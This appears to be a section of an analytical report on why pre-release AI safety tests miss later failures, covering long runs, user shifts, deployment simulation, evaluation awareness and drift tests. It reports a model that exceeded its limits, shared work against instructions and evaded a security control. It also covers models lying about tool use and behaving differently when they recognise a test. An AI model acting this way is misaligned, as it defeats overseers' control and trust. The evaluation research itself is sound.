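Longer runs give a model more opportunities to do something harmful. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action in each hour of work. A one-hour test would reveal such an action once in 1,000 runs on average, but a 100-hour job would have a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999^100) of including at least one. The chance could be higher if a long job presents obstacles that a short test never reaches.

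OpenAI encountered this problem with an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, the company let some staff use the model under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In some cases, it acted outside the limits set for it, shared work publicly against its instructions and worked around a security control. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused access.

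OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents. It reports that when the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use. The company had found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, so it trained this model to keep following them. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue.

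Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards succeed.

OpenAI deserves credit for pausing access and publishing the failures, but it gave no figures for the number of runs, the frequency of incidents or the share that the new monitor missed. The replayed situations were also the ones that had prompted the safeguards, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of failure. The quiet weeks afterwards prove little either, because by the rule of three, even 1,000 long sessions without a serious incident would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%.

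The case shows that tests designed for shorter work can miss failures that appear soon after people give a model longer jobs. The model was also new, so we can't tell from this case how much of the trouble came from the length of the runs. Because OpenAI limited access to the model at first, it found the failures before outside customers could encounter them.

### Strong elicitation and safety margins

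A developer could reply that early verdicts are still reliable if testers prepare for these changes. Testers can elicit a model's capabilities with the best available tools, scaffolds and budgets, then add a safety margin for improvements they can't foresee. Davidson and colleagues recommended both in 2023. They cited a rule Anthropic used at the time, under which a model counted as passing a dangerous-capability task if it succeeded in just 10% of attempts. The rule sensibly allows for persistence, since a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

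It is hard to decide how much elicitation is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to match the effort a motivated attacker would probably make, but acknowledges that someone can always improve a model's performance further and that the right amount of effort remains an open question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy with a similar aim and criticizes it for not stating what resources it assumes attackers have. Without that detail, outsiders can't judge whether the tests were strong enough.

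In an example from AISI, a model might succeed on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million. If a company considered 20% dangerous and ran only the smaller test, it would wrongly clear the model with 15 points to spare. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of points. Going from 2 million tokens to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points in this example. A margin of 10 points below the danger threshold would therefore cover a budget only about 3.6 times as large as the one tested.

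A larger budget also raised the time horizon, from 2 hours to 14, so a company worried about 14-hour tasks would have to act when its small-budget test showed two hours. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the small-budget horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months, so a company that ignored the effect of budget might recognize a dangerous level of ability about a year late. The delay would be shorter if progress has sped up, as the results for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest it may have.

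A margin meant to cover larger budgets could be gone on the day of release, because attackers can already buy 50 million tokens for about $10 at AISI's prices. Testers should therefore measure performance at large budgets directly. This is expensive when they need many tasks and repeated runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens, which is one reason the institute built optstop, a tool that ends repeated runs once an estimate is precise enough. Testers can also limit the expense by reserving the largest budgets for tasks on which the score is still rising.

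The margin then has to cover only cheaper computing and undiscovered techniques. If the price of tokens halves, the same money buys twice as many. In AISI's example, a 10-point margin would cover one halving but not two. A new scaffold could use it up much faster. Ten points would cover most of the differences Liu and Han measured, but not Starace's 28 points or the gain of almost 35 points Kang and colleagues got from MiMo.

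A margin of 35 points would cover all these cases, but it would also classify many harmless models as dangerous. Some tests leave no room for a margin because the model already gets the top score. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest hacking tasks every time, even with the small budget, so only harder tasks could reveal further improvement.

A moderate margin is most defensible when the developer can still act after release. Davidson and colleagues point out that a company can use a smaller margin if it monitors how people use the model and can restrict risky features. The company must then record the computing budget and scaffold used in the evaluation, and reopen the evaluation when someone demonstrates a gain larger than the margin. Once people have downloaded the weights, however, the developer can't see most of the new setups or withdraw the model, so the original margin has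 to be large enough to cover later gains for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

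## New users and new uses

The failure rate can rise even if the weights, system prompt and scaffold stay the same, because the input distribution D can change. New groups of people may start using the model, or existing users may find new purposes for it. People also adapt to a model. Attackers, for example, learn which requests get past its safeguards. Adaptation is especially dangerous because it moves D toward the inputs on which the model fails most often.

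### How a small group can raise the average

Suppose a model fails in 1% of uses by one group, such as people in a mental health crisis, and in 0.1% of uses by everyone else. The group accounts for 1% of use when the developer tests the model and 10% a year later.

| Per million uses | During testing | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Uses by the group | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures in the group | 100 | 1,000 |
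| Failures among everyone else | 990 | 900 |
| All failures | 1,090 | 1,900 |

The overall failure rate rises by about 74%, from 0.109% to 0.190%, although the model behaves the same way with each person as before. The group's share of all failures rises from 9% to 53%. If the model fails k times as often with one group as with everyone else, and that group makes up a share w of use, the overall rate is proportional to 1 + (k − 1)w. Here the rate rises by a factor of 1.9/1.09, or about 1.74.

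A developer that has measured each group's failure rate separately can use the same formula to plan ahead. If the highest acceptable rate were 0.15%, for example, the model would exceed it once the group reached about 5.6% of use, and the developer could reopen the evaluation before that point. This works only if the developer can recognize the group in its traffic, which is hard when the group consists of people in distress.

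### Younger users

*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports survey data from Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of technology. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, and nearly three-quarters of children had used a chatbot by age 13.

An answer that suits an adult may be a failure for a ten-year-old. The input x therefore has to include who is asking, and a good result with adult testers doesn't show that the model will respond well to a child who types the same words. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company used to specify one ideal behavior for all its users, but added protections for users it knew were under 18 as ChatGPT grew. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a child who poses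 as an adult may not get these protections.

### Personal and emotional use

Existing users can also change D by finding new purposes for a model. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in its account of the GPT-4o update that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it "didn't see as much even a year ago". The company had not made this use a primary focus, though it did already test answers to questions about topics such as suicide and health. But testing single answers can't show what happens when someone discusses every important decision with a chatbot for months.

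Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital later surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026 (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, 2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% of them had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

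Such use extends beyond young people. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. In a 2025 survey of about 1,058 people in 70 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week.

The percentages differ partly because the surveys asked about different things. Each survey covers only one point in time, so none measures growth, and the evidence that personal use has grown comes mainly from OpenAI's own observation. Gallup also used nonprobability online samples in 14 of its 16 countries, and these may overrepresent people who spend a lot of time online, who may also use AI more.

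Another problem is that surveys count people, whereas D counts uses. Someone who once asked a chatbot for comfort and someone who talks to it for hours every evening each count once in the 33%. A developer can measure the share of uses from its own traffic, if its privacy rules allow it.

Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Its researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI companionship affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes research by OpenAI and MIT with a similar uncertainty. The researchers analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already unhappy may use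 it more.

Companion users are lonelier on average than other young people, so tests of companion use should include lonely people, whatever explains the link. The cause matters for determining whether the model is harming them, and finding it would take an experiment that varies how much people use the model or how it responds.

### Failures in long conversations

Someone who treats a chatbot as a confidant may have very long conversations with it. The model's input at each turn includes the earlier conversation, so the same message produces a different input at turn 200 than in a new chat. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates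 its safeguards after many more messages. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

A made-up example shows how this weakening differs from the effect of length alone. If a model has a 0.01% chance of failing at each message, a conversation of 200 messages has about a 2% chance of containing a failure. If the chance per message rises to 0.1% after the 50th message, the conversation has about a 14% chance of containing one. Testers who stopped every conversation at 50 messages would see a failure in about 0.5% of them in both cases, so they could not detect the weakening.

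In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports their allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months. OpenAI's statement about long conversations makes such a failure plausible but doesn't establish what happened in this case or what caused his death.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the changes reduced responses that fell short of its desired behavior by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives more detail:

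| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Desired responses in conversations about suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Desired responses in cases of emotional dependency | 50% | 97% |

The company also put the new model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%.

The 50% matters most for deciding when to stop testing. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, three months after acknowledging the growth in personal use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress at the launch. It therefore released the model before finishing the tests for a use it already knew about. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it would include emotional dependency and mental health emergencies in its safety tests of later models.

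OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an update, published in May, that helps ChatGPT notice signs of danger that build up gradually. In long conversations designed to be difficult, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

OpenAI gave no absolute rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves 10%. If the figure is a relative increase in the share of safe responses, as it seems to be, that share can't have started above 67%, or it would have ended above 100%. That is far below the 95% from October. OpenAI had chosen especially hard cases for the new test, so the lower share doesn't show that ChatGPT had become worse. But the October figure evidently depended heavily on which long conversations OpenAI had tested.

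Danger signs can also be spread over several conversations. A request may look harmless in a new chat even though the user said the day before that they intended to hurt someone. The May update therefore added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors. Testers who begin every conversation with an empty history would miss both the original problem and any harm from a mistaken summary.

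### People who adapt to the model

New groups of users and new purposes change D largely without regard to where the model is weak, but attackers look for its weak points. They can reword a request that fails, and a wording that works can spread to thousands of other people within hours.

In the paraphrasing experiment by Angell and colleagues, one rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. If 10,000 people a day sent that model the original question, it would give a harmful answer about once every 800 days. If someone posted the rewording online and a tenth of those people used it instead, the model would give about 280 harmful answers a day, even though the model had not changed.

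The rule of three doesn't hold for attacks, because attackers deliberately choose inputs unlike those in the test set. Testers can search for effective attacks themselves, but attackers will keep searching after the testers stop. The developer needs to keep looking for new attacks in its traffic after release and try each one on the current model.

People adapt to enforcement as well as to refusals. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes steps to detect and stop banned users who open new accounts. Any who evade detection look like new customers in the company's data, so the company can't reliably count attackers by counting accounts.

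### The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining agent software, which security professionals had developed to test their own defenses, with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Both D and s in the formula had changed, because more criminals were using models and were running them in scaffolds made for hacking.

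The NCSC noted that the software works faster and searches more thoroughly than human attackers, and costs little to run. However, it exploited only familiar weaknesses, and its tools provided no capability that a typical attacker would lack. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

The statement concerns many models and doesn't show that any one evaluation was wrong. Testers may have concluded correctly that a model gave attackers no new abilities, and attacks could still have increased because ordinary hacking had become cheaper. Testers therefore have reason to ask both what the model lets one skilled attacker do and how many more people could afford to attack if they had it. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes a similar distinction, predicting that AI will probably not change attackers' goals but is highly likely to increase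 their speed, scale and efficiency.

The size of the rise is unclear because the public statement gives no figures. These attacks are also easy to detect, so defenders may notice a larger share of them than of attacks by careful humans.

The change also took time to become visible. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping to uncover many more software vulnerabilities, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. A developer that waits for such a statement before retesting its model may be two months late. Its own records may not help much either, because resellers hide who the real users are and the developer can't see how downloaded models are used.

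### Why early trials miss later groups

In the example at the start of this section, the risky group made up 1% of use during testing, so an early trial with a random sample of 5,000 conversations would include about 50 from that group. If the group's failure rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 would contain a failure. The other 4,950 conversations would produce about five failures, and the total would not reveal that one group was at much greater risk.

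A larger trial would help only with groups that already use the model, since five million conversations, like 5,000, would include none from a group that hasn't started using it. Evaluators also can't assume that results from one country will hold in another. Gallup found that about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. The Digital Wellness Lab (2026) concluded from research on teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States that AI's benefits and risks depend on where they live, how often they use it and who they are.

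A two-week trial also can't include anyone who has relied on the model for a year, and attackers have little reason to reveal their best methods while the developer is watching closely. Even a perfectly random sample of current users therefore covers only the people, habits and attacks present during those two weeks.

Recruiting people from a specific group is often better than enlarging the whole trial. In 1,000 conversations with the risky group, testers would expect ten failures, compared with one if the group were like everyone else, and that difference would be easy to notice. However, the developer has to think of the group first. Some groups, such as people in crisis or young children, also need to be played by experts because a real trial could harm them.

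OpenAI argued in July 2026 that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use, and that developers should therefore combine tests with limited, monitored deployment. This is good advice for finding the failures that early users encounter, but limiting access also limits who those users are. OpenAI's staff could discover that a long-running model worked around security controls, but they could hardly have shown how a lonely 15-year-old would use it. Each time developers open a model to a substantially different group, they should sample the new traffic and test the kinds of use that have grown. Older conversations are a poor substitute because they come from the model's previous users.

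## Forecasting behavior before release and checking it afterwards

Before a release, a developer usually has millions of conversations between the public and the previous model, but none with the new one. OpenAI uses these earlier conversations for deployment simulation, a method it described in June 2026. The company uses the new model to replay parts of recent conversations, measures how often the model misbehaves, and uses that rate to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists the method among those the company currently uses.

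### How deployment simulation works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each message and everything before it, and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
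4. Add any important new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each one, and record how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading procedures to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Ordinary safety tests mostly use prompts that experts expect to cause trouble, so they can't show how often such prompts come up. Deployment simulation gets that frequency from the conversations. In the failure-rate formula, it combines the new model's weights with the old model's input distribution. The developer also sets the grading procedures in step 4, so it can't change its definition of a failure after seeing the results.

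OpenAI tried the method on four of its "Thinking" models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. GPT-5 graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hate speech and lying about using tools. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

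### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times as common as others. Last year's rates would probably also correlate well with this year's.

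Comparing the forecasts with two simpler methods is more informative. The first was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" test, which covers nine kinds of disallowed content and uses conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The second was to assume that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, for rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | Challenging Prompts: 7 of 13 |
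| Correct direction, for smaller changes | 8 of 14 | Challenging Prompts: 9 of 14 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Challenging Prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | No change: 9 of 20 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate, for rates that changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | No change: 3 of 11 |

The simulation was clearly better than the older test at predicting the direction of large changes, though part of the gap comes from one category, extremism. The older test found no extremism failures in any model and so predicted no change, which accounts for three of its six errors. It was right in seven of the other ten cases. For small changes, both methods did little better than chance.

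A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

Predicting no change from GPT-5.2 was hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior were close to GPT-5.2's. The scoring rule also gave the most weight to common kinds of misbehavior. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts in 322 of every 100,000 answers. The simulation had predicted 127, while GPT-5.2's rate of 268 was much closer. For lying about tools, the simulation predicted 198 and the actual rate was 207, compared with 65 for GPT-5.2, so the simulation's advantage there nearly offset its disadvantage on made-up facts.

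The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. A developer that trusted the simulation would have expected the rate to fall sharply from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it roughly tripled.

OpenAI registered its first predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. The researchers later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the alternatives, which made the simulation look worse by comparison. The March predictions did not significantly beat either the older test (p = 0.13) or the assumption of no change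 (p = 0.64). After all the revisions, the advantage over the older test was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the paper warns against treating this as confirmation. The improved simulation may well do better next time, but OpenAI could have used only the March predictions to decide about the release.

### The search for new misbehavior

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI discovered it only after release. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, which the researchers already knew existed.

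The researchers also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, found no new kind of misbehavior, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004%, about seven times lower. They used the higher figure because they assumed the search might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. A behavior with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times in the sample, so it would very probably reach ten. The conclusion still depends on the search never missing a behavior that appears at least ten times.

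Neither the search nor the forecast is designed for failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, the limit OpenAI gives. For rarer failures, developers need red teaming or ways of extrapolating from near misses.

### Unrealistic tests and outdated conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs technically from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. They then had three rates for each kind of misbehavior:

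- F, the original forecast, from GPT-5.4's answers in GPT-5.2's conversations
- S, from new answers by GPT-5.4 in its own conversations
- R, the actual rate in use

The total error is R/F = (R/S) × (S/F). R and S involve the same model and the same conversations, so R/S measures how unrealistic the simulation was. S and F differ only in the conversations, so S/F measures the effect of using old ones. For example, if F were 5, S were 6 and R were 30, the forecast would be too low by a factor of 6. The simulation would account for a factor of 5 and the old conversations for a factor of 1.2. The two errors can also have opposite effects on the forecast, in which case they offset each other and the total error hides them.

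For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they didn't generate answers with the same software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, so if they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better.

Forecasts based on old conversations may be less accurate for other releases. The check covered the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, when most people were probably still using it much like GPT-5.2. A model with a major new tool could change their habits much more. The researchers also found that many rates varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. Changes in traffic may explain this, but OpenAI also revised system prompts during those weeks. Either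 way, sampling the most recent conversations seems better than sampling a long period.

### Why replay cannot show how users adapt

Deployment simulation generates only one new answer per conversation. The old model wrote the earlier answers, and the user wrote each follow-up message in response to them. The replay therefore measures how the new model behaves when it takes over a conversation from the old model.

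A replay can't show how people would react to a new model's answers, because their reactions create inputs that did not exist when the developer took its sample. If the new model is more flattering than its predecessor, a replay can catch a flattering answer, but it can't show whether the user would then confide more, ask for riskier advice or come back every day. It also can't show what new trick an attacker would try after each refusal.

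OpenAI reports that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates in early experiments. However, a longer simulation needs something to play the user, and a model that imitates past users cannot reliably predict how people will react to a model they have never used. The developer has to learn that from new traffic after release.

### Coding agents and outside auditors

Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent. A coding session may involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, and tested this approach on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions.

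The invented responses were poor until this second model was given the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to network services. A third model was used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time before the second model had this extra information, and 49.5% of the time once it had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 both to invent the responses and to judge them, so a better judge might still detect differences.

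Auditors outside a company don't have its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, surprisingly good for such old data. But for six kinds of agent-related misbehavior, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. For now, outside auditors can use this method to check an ordinary chatbot but not an agent.

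### Evaluation awareness

If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, the result may not carry over to real use, even if testers repeat the test many times. The clues that reveal the test are part of the input x, so the test may accurately measure the failure rate on inputs that users never send.

OpenAI measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. It asked another copy of the model to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. It also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade it.

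| Measurement | Real conversations | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% to 76.0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

Replayed conversations look real to the model because everything except the last answer comes from a real conversation. Ordinary tests are often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some real users also send ChatGPT schoolwork or informal tests, which helps explain why the model misclassified 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

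The 26.8% comes almost entirely from a single test about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs in its group. In many of the other alignment tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned being tested. The simulation in the table also used GPT-5.2's own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own.

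In the newest results, from the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites the institute's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These studies used different models, tests and definitions, so the figures don't form a single trend. But testers can't assume that a current model will mistake their scenarios for real use, or that it will mention its suspicion.

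Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six behaved worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

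In a follow-up experiment, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the correct purpose of the test shifted them substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The results therefore seem to depend more on what the model infers the testers want than on whether it detects a test. Testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by applying a standard penalty to the score, because the error can go either way. They need to compare the model's behavior in tests and in real use for each kind of situation, which OpenAI has started to do.

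### Measuring drift between versions

After release, a developer needs to know whether each update has changed the system's behavior. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for comparing version t with the next version, t+1:

D_{t,t+1} = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or approving an action. (D_{t,t+1} measures change, unlike the input distribution D_t in the failure-rate formula.) In practice, the developer runs both versions on a fixed set of requests and counts how often their outcome types differ.

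Suppose the choices differ for 40 of 10,000 requests, so D_{t,t+1} is 0.4%. In 30 cases the new version answers a harmless question that the old one declined, in 8 it does the reverse, and in 2 it approves a payment that the old version passed to a person. The statistic gives all 40 cases the same weight and doesn't show which changes are improvements. Abbas and colleagues recommend using it to find requests that need inspection, of which the two payments matter most in this example.

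The statistic also can't detect a change in what an answer says. If both versions answer a medical question but only the new answer is dangerous, both count as the same type of outcome. The developer therefore has to grade the answers as well. Abbas and colleagues also advise testing each update on new requests of kinds the fixed set doesn't cover.

Randomness in a model's responses can also raise D_{t,t+1}. If a model declines a borderline request half the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on it half the time. If a tenth of the test requests are like this, D_{t,t+1} will be about 5% even when the model hasn't changed. Developers can measure this background level by running the old version twice and comparing the results.

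### A drift test with known precision

Kaplan (October 2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, turns this kind of comparison into a full measuring procedure. "Disposition" here means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Kaplan treats a drift test like a laboratory scale, which technicians check by weighing the same object twice and by weighing objects of known mass.

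Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. He used 30 questions to test whether a model would decline more resources or power than its task needed, and another 30 to test whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions had six wordings. He also included 35 plainly harmful requests. Another model classified the answers as aligned or not, and Kaplan defined drift as the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

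To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan compared the models with a copy trained only on correct answers. The table shows the drift, in percentage points, on the questions about resources and power.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
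|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen can reason before it answers, and users can switch this off to save time and money. With reasoning on, the model seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights showed drift that grew steadily with the share of harmful answers. When that share was 75%, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. The reasoning was usually aligned, so the model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions.

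Kaplan measured the noise by asking every version every question twice. Two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. The judge model, which classified the answers, contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

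The smallest drift that such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. That is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the margin needed for 80% detection. For the questions about resources and power, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures requires four times as many questions.

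Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel because the same judge grades both versions. They cancel only if they affect both versions equally, and the classifier that Nikkumbh and colleagues used seemed to grade the fine-tuned model more harshly, so a few human checks of both versions are still worthwhile. The study also covers only deliberate fine-tuning of small models, so it doesn't show how much drift ordinary updates to commercial models cause.

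### "No significant change" and "nearly unchanged"

Two versions of a model may differ a lot even when a developer finds no statistically significant difference between them, because a small test can miss a large change. If a model's failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, a comparison with 200 runs of each version would usually find no significant difference. A developer that reports only significant changes can therefore make its updates look safer by testing them less.

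To show that two versions are nearly the same, testers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest change they would accept, called the margin. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the change:

measured change ± 1.645 × standard error

If the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero, any change is probably smaller than the margin. Testers use a 90% interval because they make two checks, one for an increase and one for a decrease, each with a 5% risk of error. A small test makes the interval wide, which makes equivalence harder to show. If the true failure rate is 1% for both versions and the margin is half a percentage point, testers need about 6,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

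Two of Kaplan's results illustrate the difference. With reasoning off, Qwen trained on 25% harmful answers showed a drift of −4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from roughly −9 to 0, so the model could have become considerably worse. It probably had, since it also gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, while the copy trained on correct advice gave none. With reasoning on, the result for training on 75% harmful answers was not significant either, but the interval lay within about 3 points of zero, which is good evidence that the model's answers had barely changed in that setting.

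The 3-point bound has limits. The two versions ran on different servers, and Kaplan found that readings of an identical model could differ by up to about 3 points between servers. Kaplan also chose the 5-point reference margin after making the measurements. A developer should choose its margin beforehand, because otherwise it may pick one that its results already meet.

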